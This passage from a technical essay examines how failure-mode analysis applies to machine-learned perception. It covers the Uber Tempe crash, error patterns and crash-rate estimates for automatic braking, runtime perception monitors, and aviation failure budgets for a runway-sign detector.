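| 5.6 | 113 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 105 m | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 84 m | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 78 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
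| 3.8 to 2.7 | 76 to 54 m | Alternates several times between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 52 m | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 50 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 30 m | Unknown | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 24 m | Bicycle | On a collision course |

The class in the last row comes from *Blind Spot*, a newsletter account of the crash, and the time comes from the NTSB's final report. *Blind Spot* adds that at 1.5 seconds the software had planned to swerve around an object it classified as static, and that it dropped the plan when it recognised that the object was moving.

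By then the car could no longer stop in time within its software's braking limits. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase the braking by up to 5 m/s³, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. At 45 mph the car needed about 42 metres to stop, including about 26 metres travelled during those 1.4 seconds, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before reaching Herzberg. At 2.5 seconds before impact it still had room to stop, but the software predicted that she would continue along the next lane.

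The NTSB reports that when a hazard required harder braking than these limits allowed, the software held back its planned braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If it still couldn't avoid the collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. This choice relied on an attentive operator, but according to the NTSB she was streaming a television show and looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

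The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture, its poor oversight of operators and its decision to remove the second operator from its test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had made that change less than five months before the crash. Either better classification or an operator who was watching the road might have saved Herzberg.

### Rows for the Tempe crash

Four classes give 12 possible confusions, and three of them occurred in the Tempe crash, when the classifier reported a pedestrian as a vehicle, as a bicycle and as "other". A guide-word list would have different rows. Molloy and McDermid use this crash to illustrate "late" and "intermittent", and "other than" also applies because it covers any wrong class. The table compares what an analyst could see from the classifier's output alone with how Uber's rules handled it.

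| Failure mode | Effect visible in the output | Effect given Uber's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian reported as vehicle or bicycle | Wrong class | The software expects her to move along her lane, not across it |
| Pedestrian reported as other | No known class | The software expects her to stay where she is |
| Intermittent: the class keeps changing | An unsteady label | Each change discards her earlier positions, so the software doesn't work out that she is crossing |
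| Late: the software recognises the hazard at 1.2 seconds | A late report | The car can't stop within its braking limits and doesn't try to brake hard |

"Erratic/unstable function" is a better name for a label that keeps changing than the handbook's "intermittent function", because the classifier never stopped producing output. The term comes from a list of seven failure modes for automated vehicles in Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine. "No" would not belong in the table, because the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash and kept tracking her until the impact.

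The confusion with "other" is the best argument for classification FMEA. If an analyst had rated the 12 confusions using Uber's rules, they would have found that any moving road user classified as "other" was treated as a static object, with a fatal collision as the worst outcome. They would also have seen that the software made one of its least cautious predictions for its least certain label. The team could have corrected this without retraining, for example by predicting an unknown object's path from its observed movement. Treating every unknown object as a pedestrian would be simpler, but the car would then brake for plastic bags, and Uber was already worried about false alarms.

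Classification FMEA would probably have missed the effect of the changing labels. Incurred severity compares one reported class with one true class in a single scene, but the software lost Herzberg's earlier positions because the class changed between scenes, at least six times in a little over four seconds. Even a switch to the correct class, "pedestrian", at 2.5 seconds would, by the NTSB's description, have made the software discard her earlier positions again and left it with no goal for her, because there was no crosswalk nearby. The software would then have needed time to observe her movement again, with only about 0.4 seconds left in which to start braking. A classification FMEA has no row for this error because it counts a pedestrian reported as a pedestrian as correct.

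An analyst using "intermittent" would have had a suitable row but might have entered a mild effect. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the class alternated between vehicle and "other", and under both labels the software placed Herzberg outside the car's path. Someone who saw only the classifier's output would have seen it switching between two wrong labels, neither clearly worse than the other. Someone who knew only the path prediction might also have found nothing wrong, since discarding an object's old positions when its class changes makes sense if the change means that the system had confused two objects. The danger is apparent only when the two are considered together. By FMEA convention it belongs in the effects column, but it will be recorded there only if the team analysing the classifier asks the team analysing path prediction what a change of class does.

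The causes column would have raised a different problem, because Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip. In ISO 21448 terms, the classifier had an insufficiency, perhaps in recognizing people pushing bicycles at night, and Herzberg's crossing was the triggering condition. The rule about earlier positions is a much more conventional cause than anything inside a classifier, because it was a design decision that someone could read in the specification and change.

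### Labels applied afterwards

A table with all 12 confusions was bound to contain the three that occurred, so their presence isn't evidence that the method predicts accidents. Molloy and McDermid also chose their illustrations after the crash. The table would have helped only if a team working in 2017 had rated these rows highly enough to act on them, and the NTSB's timeline doesn't show whether a team would have. A fairer test would give analysts the specification of a system whose failures they don't know and compare their tables with its later incidents.

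A team could have made some of these judgements before any test drive. The 2.1 seconds needed to stop follow from the speed and the braking limits, so the team could have specified that recognising a hazard less than 2.1 seconds before impact counts as "late". It could also have limited how often a tracked object's class may change, but someone would have had to know why that mattered.

Uber's repair is also hard to judge for this reason. According to the NTSB, Uber changed how its software combines sensor data after the crash and made path prediction use an object's earlier positions. Fortune reported that the company told investigators the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 80 metres away, nearly twice the distance it needed to stop. But Uber's engineers knew which crash the new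 software had to avoid, so its success there is weak evidence that it would handle the next unusual road user.

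## Errors over time in automatic braking

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a vehicle that has stopped in its lane. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 20² / (2 × 6), or about 33 metres, to stop. If its detector can recognise the vehicle from 60 metres away, the car has a margin of 27 metres, which it covers in 1.3 seconds. At 10 frames per second (a frame is one camera image or one laser scan), the detector has 13 frames in which to find the vehicle before the car must brake. Each missed frame reduces the margin by 2 metres, and 13 missed frames in a row use up nearly all of it.

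A team analysing the function "detect a stopped vehicle ahead" could write "no function" whether the detector missed one frame or 13. "Intermittent function" also leaves out how many frames the detector missed, and when. The Tempe crash showed that a sequence of outputs can be dangerous even if an analyst would rate each output on its own as mild. For braking, the team can work out which sequences are dangerous, because the physics of stopping is simple.

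### Working backwards from a crash

In their error model, STEAM, Czarnecki and Kuwajima define a hazardous error pattern as a specification of the size and timing of the errors that would make the vehicle behave unsafely. One pattern covers many sequences of errors. For example, a pattern might specify the total time for which the detector misses a vehicle during one approach, whether all at once or in several stretches. Their method for finding the patterns, MoSAFE, starts from unsafe braking and works back through the software one component at a time to identify the inputs that would make each component produce the unsafe output.

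The first step considers only the car's motion, not the software. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) brakes gently, at 1 m/s², to stop 5 metres behind a stationary vehicle. This takes 15 seconds, or 150 steps of a tenth of a second. They then interrupt the braking. During an interruption, the car behaves as if the road were clear and accelerates at 1 m/s² up to its set speed. Afterwards, it brakes as hard as necessary, up to 8 m/s².

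An interruption can come early or late, and there may be several of them, so there are a huge number of cases. Czarnecki and Kuwajima reduce them with a theorem, stated without proof, that a single interruption can always lead to a faster impact than several with the same total length. For example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s, as does a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment. They therefore only need to calculate the worst single interruption.

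| Total interruption | Fastest possible impact | Worst injury to people in the front seats |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 19 km/h | None |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 28 km/h | Light or moderate |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 37 km/h | Severe |
| 3.57 to 7.83 s | 54 km/h | Life-threatening or fatal |

Fewer than 19 interrupted steps out of 150, each a tenth of a second long, can't cause a collision, and fewer than 36 can't cause a life-threatening one. The team can therefore write one row for each length of interruption, with a different severity in each, instead of giving every row for missed pedestrians a severity of 10. The injury classes come from crash statistics for belted occupants of the car that fails to brake, so they don't apply to someone standing behind the stopped vehicle.

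By Czarnecki and Kuwajima's equations, the shortest dangerous interruption begins late, when the car has already slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is about 8 metres from the stopped vehicle. The car then speeds up for two seconds and has too little room left to stop.

In the same model, a large and lasting error can be harmless. If the car always brakes 14 per cent less than it should, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres. Even at half the required braking, it overshoots by less than 2 metres, well within the 5-metre gap. The car keeps recalculating how hard it has to brake, so it makes up for the shortfall as it gets closer. An FMEA team that saw "partial function: half the braking" next to "no function for two seconds" would probably not guess that only the second can cause a crash.

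### Back through the software

The second step adds the components. A tracker between the detector and the braking software links the detections in successive frames and keeps an object on its list for a few frames after the detector loses it. In the model, the car stops braking whenever the tracker has dropped the vehicle, so the dangerous pattern is the same for the tracker as for the brakes, 19 or more steps out of 150.

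The exact pattern for the detector is harder to describe, because the tracker compensates for short runs of misses. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use a simpler, cautious limit. The tracker never adds misses, so a collision requires the detector to miss at least 19 frames. Some sequences with more than 19 misses are harmless, such as those where the misses are spread out. Counting them as dangerous makes the requirement stricter than necessary, but the limit still covers every dangerous sequence.

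The backward analysis stops at the neural network because nobody can determine which images would produce 19 misses. Czarnecki and Kuwajima instead divide driving conditions into groups, for example by type of vehicle, road and weather, and estimate from tests how often the pattern occurs in each group. They argue that these estimates can be enough to show that a system is safe without identifying what triggered the misses, although ISO 21448 asks for the triggering conditions. A detector may miss a vehicle because of the background or because of noise that nobody can describe, and it may be impossible to produce a second image that differs only in that respect.

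If they are right, a team could fill in the occurrence column for a learned function and leave the causes column nearly empty, which would be a substantial change to FMEA. Without causes, the remedies are general. Czarnecki and Kuwajima list improving the detector, making the rest of the software more tolerant of its errors, and keeping the car out of conditions where errors are too frequent. The argument also depends on the groups, and one such as overturned lorries could be missing from the test data, like the firefighter in Gauerhof's example.

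They tested the method on a real automated driving system in a simulator. The system uses a neural network to detect objects from lidar (laser scanning) data, and its tracker compensates for up to 9 missed frames. After they fitted the model to this car, it predicted that 16 missed frames would be safe. They then hid the stopped vehicle from the tracker for 23 to 27 frames in a row, starting at the worst moment, and ran each case 100 times. Collisions occurred in none of the runs with 23 missed frames, 17 per cent of those with 24, and all of those with 27.

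The prediction was therefore too cautious by 7 frames, mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could during the interruption, but in the simulator it accelerated more gently. Since the whole approach took 56 frames, Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose limiting how often the detector misses 24 or more frames out of 56. The test covers only unbroken runs of misses, in one situation and with one system. For scattered misses, Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on the theorem.

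Two teams would apply the failure mode "the detector misses the vehicle in 24 or more of 56 frames" in the same way. It also solves part of the problem that classification FMEA had with suppliers, who may never see the planner's rules, because the car maker does the backward analysis and gives the supplier a number to meet. But that number depends on the rest of the car. If an engineer changes the tracker so that it drops an object after 5 missed frames instead of 9, the detector's limit falls too, even though the detector is the same.

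### From a pattern to a crash rate

A team also needs to know how often the pattern occurs and how often it leads to a crash. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, had already proposed a way to calculate this. They observed that safety arguments for automated cars contained claims about the whole vehicle, such as the number of crashes per million miles, and claims about components, such as the share of traffic lights a detector finds, but didn't show how one followed from the other. Their template for the missing part, ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception), splits the probability of a crash into three factors:

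P(crash) = P(crash | situation and pattern) × P(pattern | situation) × P(situation)

The misperception pattern could be a certain number of missed frames during one approach. The first factor is the probability that the pattern ends in a crash, which a team can estimate by simulation or cautiously set to 1. The last factor is how often the car gets into the situation, which comes from traffic data. Only the middle factor depends directly on the detector, so developers who retrain it have to measure that factor again but can normally keep the other two. This limits the effect of the "Change Anything Change Everything" problem.

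Salay and colleagues analysed a car that uses the lidar detector PointPillars and approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. A braking interruption of 0.48 seconds, or 5 frames, could cause a crash. The tracker compensates for another 9 missed frames, so the dangerous pattern is 14 or more missed frames in an approach of at most 55. They then measured how often the detector missed a car ahead in single frames from KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, separating crowded scenes (more than 10 objects within 40 metres) from the rest.

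| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit, allowing for sample size | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 0.00115% | 0.206% |

The last row uses the upper limits and assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues weight the two probabilities by how common each kind of scene is and get about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Crowded scenes account for nearly nine tenths of this figure, although the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them. The crowded sample had only 67 frames, with three misses, so the allowance for sampling error is large. If the true rate were the measured 4.5 per cent, the same formula would give about 1 in 10 million. Most of the calculated risk therefore comes from a shortage of data, and the obvious action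 is to collect more crowded scenes.

To complete the calculation, Salay and colleagues assume that the car meets a stopped car at every junction and that junctions are 500 metres apart. At 40 km/h this gives 80 approaches an hour and about one crash every 125 hours. They set the first factor to 1 and were cautious elsewhere, so this should be an upper limit on the crash rate, but only if the misses are independent. They acknowledge that misses aren't independent for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car in one frame will probably miss it in every later frame too.

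### Misses that come in runs

The car in the first example had 13 frames to detect the stopped vehicle. The table shows the probability that the detector misses all 13 under four assumptions about how misses occur.

| How misses occur | Share of all frames missed | Probability of missing all 13 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, in 10% of frames | 10% | 1 in 10 trillion (10⁻¹³) |
| After a miss, the next frame is also a miss half the time | 10% | 1 in 41,000 |
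| After a miss, the next frame is also a miss 90% of the time | 10% | 1 in 35 |
| Independently, but one vehicle in 1,000 is never detected | 10.1% | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |

Developers who reported only the share of missed frames would see almost no difference between the four detectors. The detector in the last row always misses certain vehicles, perhaps lorries lying on their side. These vehicles raise its miss rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, but they make the failure ten billion times as likely as it would be if misses were independent.

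Independence is also the least plausible of the four. Successive frames are a tenth of a second apart and show the same vehicle in the same light and from nearly the same angle. Whatever makes the detector miss the vehicle in one frame, such as the shape of an overturned lorry, is usually still there in the next, although sensor noise and raindrops on the lens do change from frame to frame.

Functional FMEA assumes that engineers can estimate a rate for each failure mode. That assumption is hard to justify here because the detector's error rate is measured per frame, while the failure mode concerns a whole approach. A team can calculate the second rate from the first only by assuming that errors in different frames are independent, and the result can underestimate the true rate by a factor of billions. A calculated rate of 10⁻¹³ would receive an occurrence rating of 1, the lowest on the scale.

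A team can test approaches instead of frames. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector completely misses fewer than one vehicle in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 approaches to different vehicles without a single failure. These vehicles must also resemble the ones that stop on real roads, including rare ones, which are the hardest to find.

Salay and colleagues suggest using different formulas for typical and unusual cars. This would correct the arithmetic, but the team would have to know which cars are unusual for the detector and how common they are. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's approach of estimating the pattern's rate in tests avoids this difficulty if the tests use whole sequences. But Salay and colleagues point out that a good detector rarely produces the pattern, so a team needs a great deal of driving to observe it.

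### Errors that traffic hides

Most of the time there is no stopped vehicle ahead, and an error that would be fatal on one stretch of road has no effect on another. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye, 2022) accounts for this by multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error would cause a collision.

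They sort errors by whether the error makes the scene seem safer or more dangerous than it is. A missed vehicle and a vehicle that the detector places too far away are in the same group, because either error can prevent the car from braking. A false alarm is grouped with a vehicle placed too near. This grouping differs from the FMEA list, in which the distance error would be an "exceeding function" and the missed vehicle "no function".

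Oboril and colleagues took the traffic situations from drone recordings of German motorways. They considered a car at risk if the vehicle ahead was slowing down, or if a collision was less than 5 seconds away under cautious assumptions. Cars were at risk 31 per cent of the time at 80 to 100 km/h, 12 per cent above 130 km/h, and 19.9 per cent over all speeds. About four fifths of the errors that could cause severe injuries would therefore occur when they did no harm. German drivers have a severe motorway accident about once in 130,000 hours. An automated car could make such an error once every 20,000 hours and have a severe accident about once in 100,000 hours, which is roughly the same level.

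Oboril and colleagues also ran the calculation in the other direction, from a detector's errors to the rate of crashes. On 1.4 hours of recordings, PointPillars had three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total, which gave a predicted severe crash every 0.4 hours. They make clear that this is a poor guide to real cars, since they used an academic detector with a single sensor and assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still. The rate also depends on their choice to treat each of the 17 frames as a separate error. Counting three errors instead gives a crash about every 2.3 hours.

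Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their error rate is the same for one miss of 500 frames as for 100 misses of 5 frames each, and they plan to include duration in later work. In a car with a tracker like the one Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested, the 100 short misses would have no effect, but the long one would very likely end in a crash.

False alarms matter less in the analysis. At 130 km/h, a false alarm that makes the car brake hard for one second can cause a severe collision only if the next car is less than 20 metres behind. This result covers motorway traffic and severe injuries, so it doesn't show that false alarms are harmless in city driving.

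Multiplying the two factors assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent. Heavy rain could break this assumption, because it can make a detector miss more vehicles and also make roads slippery. If the detector's errors happened mostly in conditions where cars were at risk 60 per cent of the time instead of 20, the crash rate would triple.

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) includes time in its model. At any moment, the car is in one of six states: no hazard, a recognised hazard, an overlooked hazard, a hazard recognised late, a false alarm, or an accident. The overlooked hazard, late recognition and false alarm match the handbook's failure modes "no function", "delayed function" and "unintended function". Late recognition has its own accident risk in the model, because the car may already be unable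 to avoid the hazard.

Popov and colleagues found more than 16,000 hazards in the drone recordings for speeds of 100 to 130 km/h. Their fitted curve gives an average hazard length of about 4 seconds, though they say the curve would fail a formal test of fit. They conclude that the perception system must be very reliable, but that its allowed failure rate can be higher than the whole car's allowed crash rate, because some failures happen in harmless traffic and don't cause a crash.

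Popov and colleagues' model has a fixed probability of overlooking a hazard and assumes that overlooked hazards last about as long as the others. They mention that overlooked hazards may be of a different kind, harder to perceive and with different durations, but don't explore this. A vehicle that the detector always misses poses the same problem. In Oboril and colleagues' data, masking by traffic reduces the crash rate by a factor of about five, far too little to make up for an error of many orders of magnitude in the rate of long runs.

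### Identifying failures while driving

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a monitor that uses a list of failure modes, like an FMEA's, while the car is driving. The monitor tries to identify which failure modes are active at each moment. Some belong to a component, such as a network receiving an input unlike its training data. Others belong to an output, such as a missed or wrongly classified object. The monitor doesn't require information about how a component works, so it can treat a neural network like any other software.

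The method relies on tests that compare outputs. Suppose a car has one list of obstacles from its lidar, another from its camera and a third that combines the two. One test compares the lidar list with the camera list, and another compares the camera list with the combined list. If both tests fail, one version of the method looks for the smallest set of failures that would explain the results, which here is a single failure of the camera list.

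That is usually sensible but can be wrong. If only the camera detected the stopped vehicle, and the combined list followed the lidar, both tests would also fail. The smallest explanation would then be that the camera's list, the only correct one, was wrong, unless other tests or knowledge about the system indicated otherwise. Antonante and colleagues also calculate how many simultaneous failures a given set of tests can tell apart.

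If the lidar and the camera both miss the vehicle, their lists of obstacles agree and the test may pass. Antonante and colleagues give a similar example, in which two classifiers make the same mistake because they were trained on similar data. Tests over time can also check, for instance, that an obstacle hasn't disappeared while it should still be in view. Such a test could catch a run of misses that starts after the first detection, but not a vehicle that no sensor has detected, since that vehicle was never on a list. Antonante and colleagues found that including time improved the results slightly.

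The researchers tested their monitors in a driving simulator with Apollo, the automated driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. In realistic scenarios, the monitors detected failures early enough to stop the car before an accident, and typically needed less than 5 milliseconds. The researchers had chosen and recreated these failures.

The method assumes that the designers know the possible failure modes, for example from an FMEA. Antonante and colleagues don't consider this restrictive, because a designer can always add an "unknown failure mode" to the list. This makes any list formally complete, just as "incorrect output" does, but the monitor can mark "unknown" as active only if some test fails. The label is useful when the lidar and the camera disagree in a way that no other entry explains, and the car could then slow down as a precaution. But if both sensors miss a lorry lying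 on its side and report an empty road, "unknown" stays inactive.

An FMEA team would also struggle with the rest of the row, because it can't remove the cause of an unknown failure or rate its severity or occurrence. The team can record how often the entry becomes active on the road and examine each case, to replace "unknown" with a named failure mode and a test for it.

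## Failure budgets for detecting runway signs from aircraft

Salay and colleagues calculated a crash rate from a detector's misses. Aviation engineers work in the opposite direction. They decide how often a failure may happen, then divide this allowance among the parts of the aircraft. They start with a functional hazard assessment, in which a team asks, for each function, what would happen if it stopped working (loss) or worked incorrectly (malfunction). The team rates each resulting failure condition, the aviation term for a hazard, as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic.

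The severity of a failure determines its budget, which is the highest average probability that the designers may accept. A minor failure condition, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours, and worse conditions get smaller budgets. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives an example in which the function is "provide runway detection" and the failure mode is "runway not detected". The severity is major, so the budget is 1 in 10,000 per approach. The budget is a limit, unlike the failure frequency that an FMEA team estimates.

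Engineers then divide the budget using a fault tree, a diagram that traces the failure condition down to its causes. Hardware gets a share, but programmed software traditionally gets none because aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for it. Its developers instead follow a process whose strictness depends on a development assurance level, with A the strictest. According to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, the European body that writes aviation standards, a catastrophic failure leads to level A in a large passenger aircraft but may require only level C in many small ones.

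A neural network is software with a measurable error rate, so it could have both an assurance level and a failure budget. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects regulators to require both and shows how a budget could become a requirement for the network.

### An alert for pilots

Pai's example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. It warns pilots when they taxi towards an area marked with a No Entry sign. A neural network looks for the sign in each image from a forward-facing camera, and a simple program uses the last 12 results to decide whether to confirm a sign. If it confirms one, the braking controller sends an alert to the cockpit. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out.

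The window of 12 images follows from the time available. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres in the 3 seconds the pilot takes to react, and another 20 metres while it brakes at 6 m/s². The network has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, which is enough for 12 images at ten per second.

Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues had already analysed this system in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). They rated both loss and malfunction of the alert as minor, because pilots are supposed to look out for signs anyway. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a similar network with the same rating when it assists a pilot. If its output helped to control an autonomous aircraft, it could need level B or A. The rating therefore depends on whether an attentive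 pilot is present, even though the network's errors would be the same.

The fault tree starts from "malfunction of the alert", which is either an alert that the pilots don't need or a missing alert that they do need. The causes are a malfunction of the cockpit warning system, a random hardware failure or a malfunction of the braking controller. Following normal practice, Pai leaves out mistakes in the conventional software. The controller can also malfunction because the sign detection misleads it, in one of two ways:

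- False confirmation: the sign detection confirms a sign that isn't there.
- Failure to confirm: the sign detection doesn't confirm a sign that is there.

Pai gives this last cause a probability although nothing has broken, which departs from the usual use of fault trees.

### A missed sign and a lost alert

Pai also corrects the earlier analysis by Dmitriev and colleagues, which counted only unnecessary alerts as malfunctions and treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. Pai objects that an alert can be missing while the braking system and cockpit warning system are both working. The table compares the two classifications with the failure modes in the car industry's FMEA handbook.

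| Event | Dmitriev and colleagues | Pai | FMEA handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera is dead and no alert is possible | Loss | Loss | No function |
| The network misses a sign and no alert sounds | Loss | Malfunction | No function |
| The network reports a sign that isn't there and an alert sounds | Malfunction | Malfunction | Unintended function |

The handbook is consistent with the earlier analysis. Pilots might agree with it too, because in the first two cases they hear nothing and don't know that anything is wrong. But the two cases have different causes. Engineers can reduce the first with a better camera or a self-test, but a self-test would find nothing wrong in the second, where only better detection would help. A team that classifies missed signs as "loss" may budget for them as if they were equipment failures. In this example, the correction doesn't change the numbers, because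 both conditions are minor and Pai keeps the earlier budgets.

It could matter more in an autonomous aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on a joint project, run from 2020 to 2021 by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software. The project examined a network that detects other aircraft in flight. The table summarizes the project's hazard assessment, in which a "threat" is another aircraft on a collision course.

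| Failure | Pilot aid, no threat | Pilot aid, threat | Autonomous, no threat | Autonomous, threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, noticed | Minor | Minor | Minor | Hazardous |
| Loss, unnoticed | Major | Hazardous | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong output, noticed | Minor | Minor | Hazardous | Hazardous |
| Wrong output, unnoticed | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

For a pilot aid, loss and wrong output have the same severity ratings, which depend on whether the crew knows about the failure. For an autonomous aircraft, an unnoticed wrong output is catastrophic even without a threat, because it could make the aircraft pitch down close to the ground. An unnoticed loss without a threat is one step less severe.

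If the network misses an aircraft, the system is still running, so the error fits "wrong output" better than "loss". The error usually goes unnoticed, like a missed pedestrian, so the rows for noticed failures help mainly with equipment failures. The ratings for a pilot aid also assume that pilots stay as alert as they would be without the system, but the operator in the Tempe crash did not.

### From a flight to an image

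Dmitriev and colleagues set a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. An average flight encounters two No Entry signs, so the limit for each is 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, but it is more accurately a limit per sign, because it comes from dividing by the number of signs.

Pai then calculates how often the network may miss the sign in a single image. The program confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order, so it takes seven misses to suppress the alert. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, then:

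P(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The formula gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 12.4 per cent. Pai sets the requirement at 10 per cent, for which the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would therefore meet a limit of one missed sign in 5,000.

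The calculation can also check other designs. Dmitriev and colleagues had used a different probability distribution, allowed a miss rate of 19 per cent, and needed only five detections to confirm a sign. By Pai's formula, a system with these values would miss 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

One derived requirement is oddly strict. Pai limits the share of misses in a window of 12 images to 18.7 per cent, the average plus one standard deviation. This allows only two misses, although the program tolerates six. A network that met the 10 per cent requirement exactly would exceed the limit in about one window in nine, but this would almost never affect the alert.

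Pai assumes that the camera works, that no data get lost or corrupted, that preprocessing adds nothing misleading, and that the scene contains nothing that resembles a No Entry sign. The calculation covers only taxiing towards a real sign. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic.

The omission could be serious, because a sign is in view only briefly but a false detection can happen at any time. Suppose the network reports a nonexistent sign in 5 per cent of images, again independently, and the aircraft taxis for ten minutes. At ten images per second, the taxi contains 500 separate windows of 12 images. A threshold of six detections would produce a false alert in about one taxi in 180, and a threshold of five in about one in 11. The lower threshold would also allow the network to miss a sign in about 17 per cent of images instead of 12.4, so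 a team that looked only at missed signs would be tempted to choose it.

### How many images to test

A measured miss rate of 10 per cent doesn't prove that the true rate is below 12.4 per cent. Pai calculates the necessary number of test images, η, from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a sample is likely to be from the true average:

η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and the true rate, and δ is the acceptable probability of a larger difference. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 10 and 12.4 per cent, and δ to 1 in 1,000. These values require 26,393 images. Halving ε would quadruple this number.

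Pai calls the figure of 26,393 images pessimistic, because the inequality holds for any distribution, and mentions the normal approximation as an alternative. For a miss rate near 10 per cent, that approximation would require only about 6,800 images. Both figures assume that the images are independent and represent real operations. Images from the same approach aren't independent, so 26,393 images from 2,200 approaches would be weaker evidence than 26,393 independent images.

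A team could instead test the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ directly, by counting the approaches in which the program doesn't confirm the sign. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below the limit, the team would need about 15,000 independent approaches with no failures. This would be expensive even for a minor failure condition, and a budget a thousand times smaller would require 15 million approaches.

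By the formula for single images, a failure budget a thousand times stricter would lower the permitted miss rate only from 12.4 to about 4.4 per cent. If this were right, developers could meet the stricter budget by reducing the network's misses to about a third.

### Errors that aren't random

The failure budget relies on treating the network's errors like random hardware failures. A trained network that no longer learns is deterministic, so it makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same image. Pai argues that the error rate is still a probability because the images vary. If the network is wrong on 10 per cent of the images that aircraft encounter, its probability of failure is 10 per cent.

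This definition is sound, but it makes the probability depend on the network's surroundings as well as the network itself. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) estimates how often a runway detector misses the runway during landing. It assumes that approach angles have a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of half a degree. The same detector could have a different failure probability at an airport where aircraft approach more steeply.

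Treating the 12 images as independent trials is harder to defend. Pai concedes that they aren't independent but keeps the model for two reasons. First, Pai uses it only to set requirements, which developers must verify with real, correlated sequences. Second, random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong. Pai concludes that any network that verifiably meets the requirements will stay within the budget.

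The second reason doesn't hold for the requirement on single images. Suppose a network never recognises one sign in 100, perhaps because these signs are faded, and misses the others in 9.1 per cent of images. Its overall miss rate is 10 per cent, as required. But it completely misses at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit. A car's detector has the same problem with vehicles it never recognises.

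A good network can also fail Pai's requirement. If a network always misses the sign in the first two images, when the sign is still far away, and always finds it in the other ten, it detects every sign but has a miss rate of 17 per cent.

Pai's first reason still holds, because the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ is itself one of the requirements. Developers who verify it on whole approaches would discover the faded signs, provided they test enough approaches. The evidence for safety then comes from that test, and the limit of 10 per cent is only a training target.

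Cima and colleagues treat a neural network as an imperfect sensor and distinguish two kinds of error. Some errors affect a single image, and changing one pixel might remove them. Others occur where the network had too little training data or the task is harder, and tend to continue from one image to the next. Daedalean's network once misidentified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included a helicopter whose rotor sits on a cone-shaped part. If the resemblance caused the error, the network would probably repeat it in most images of that cone.

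To find the second kind of error, Cima and colleagues recommend measuring average errors separately for different parts of the operating conditions, since a good overall average can hide poor performance in one part. They also recommend a monitor that detects images unlike the training data, and an estimate of how often it would miss one. A team working on runway signs would have to test faded or snow-covered signs separately.

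They reject the idea that a simple safety monitor could justify a lower assurance level for the network, because recognising that the network has missed an aircraft may be as difficult as detecting the aircraft. *Formal and Practical Elements* reports that EASA considers an estimated failure probability necessary but not sufficient for certification.

### Rules in preparation

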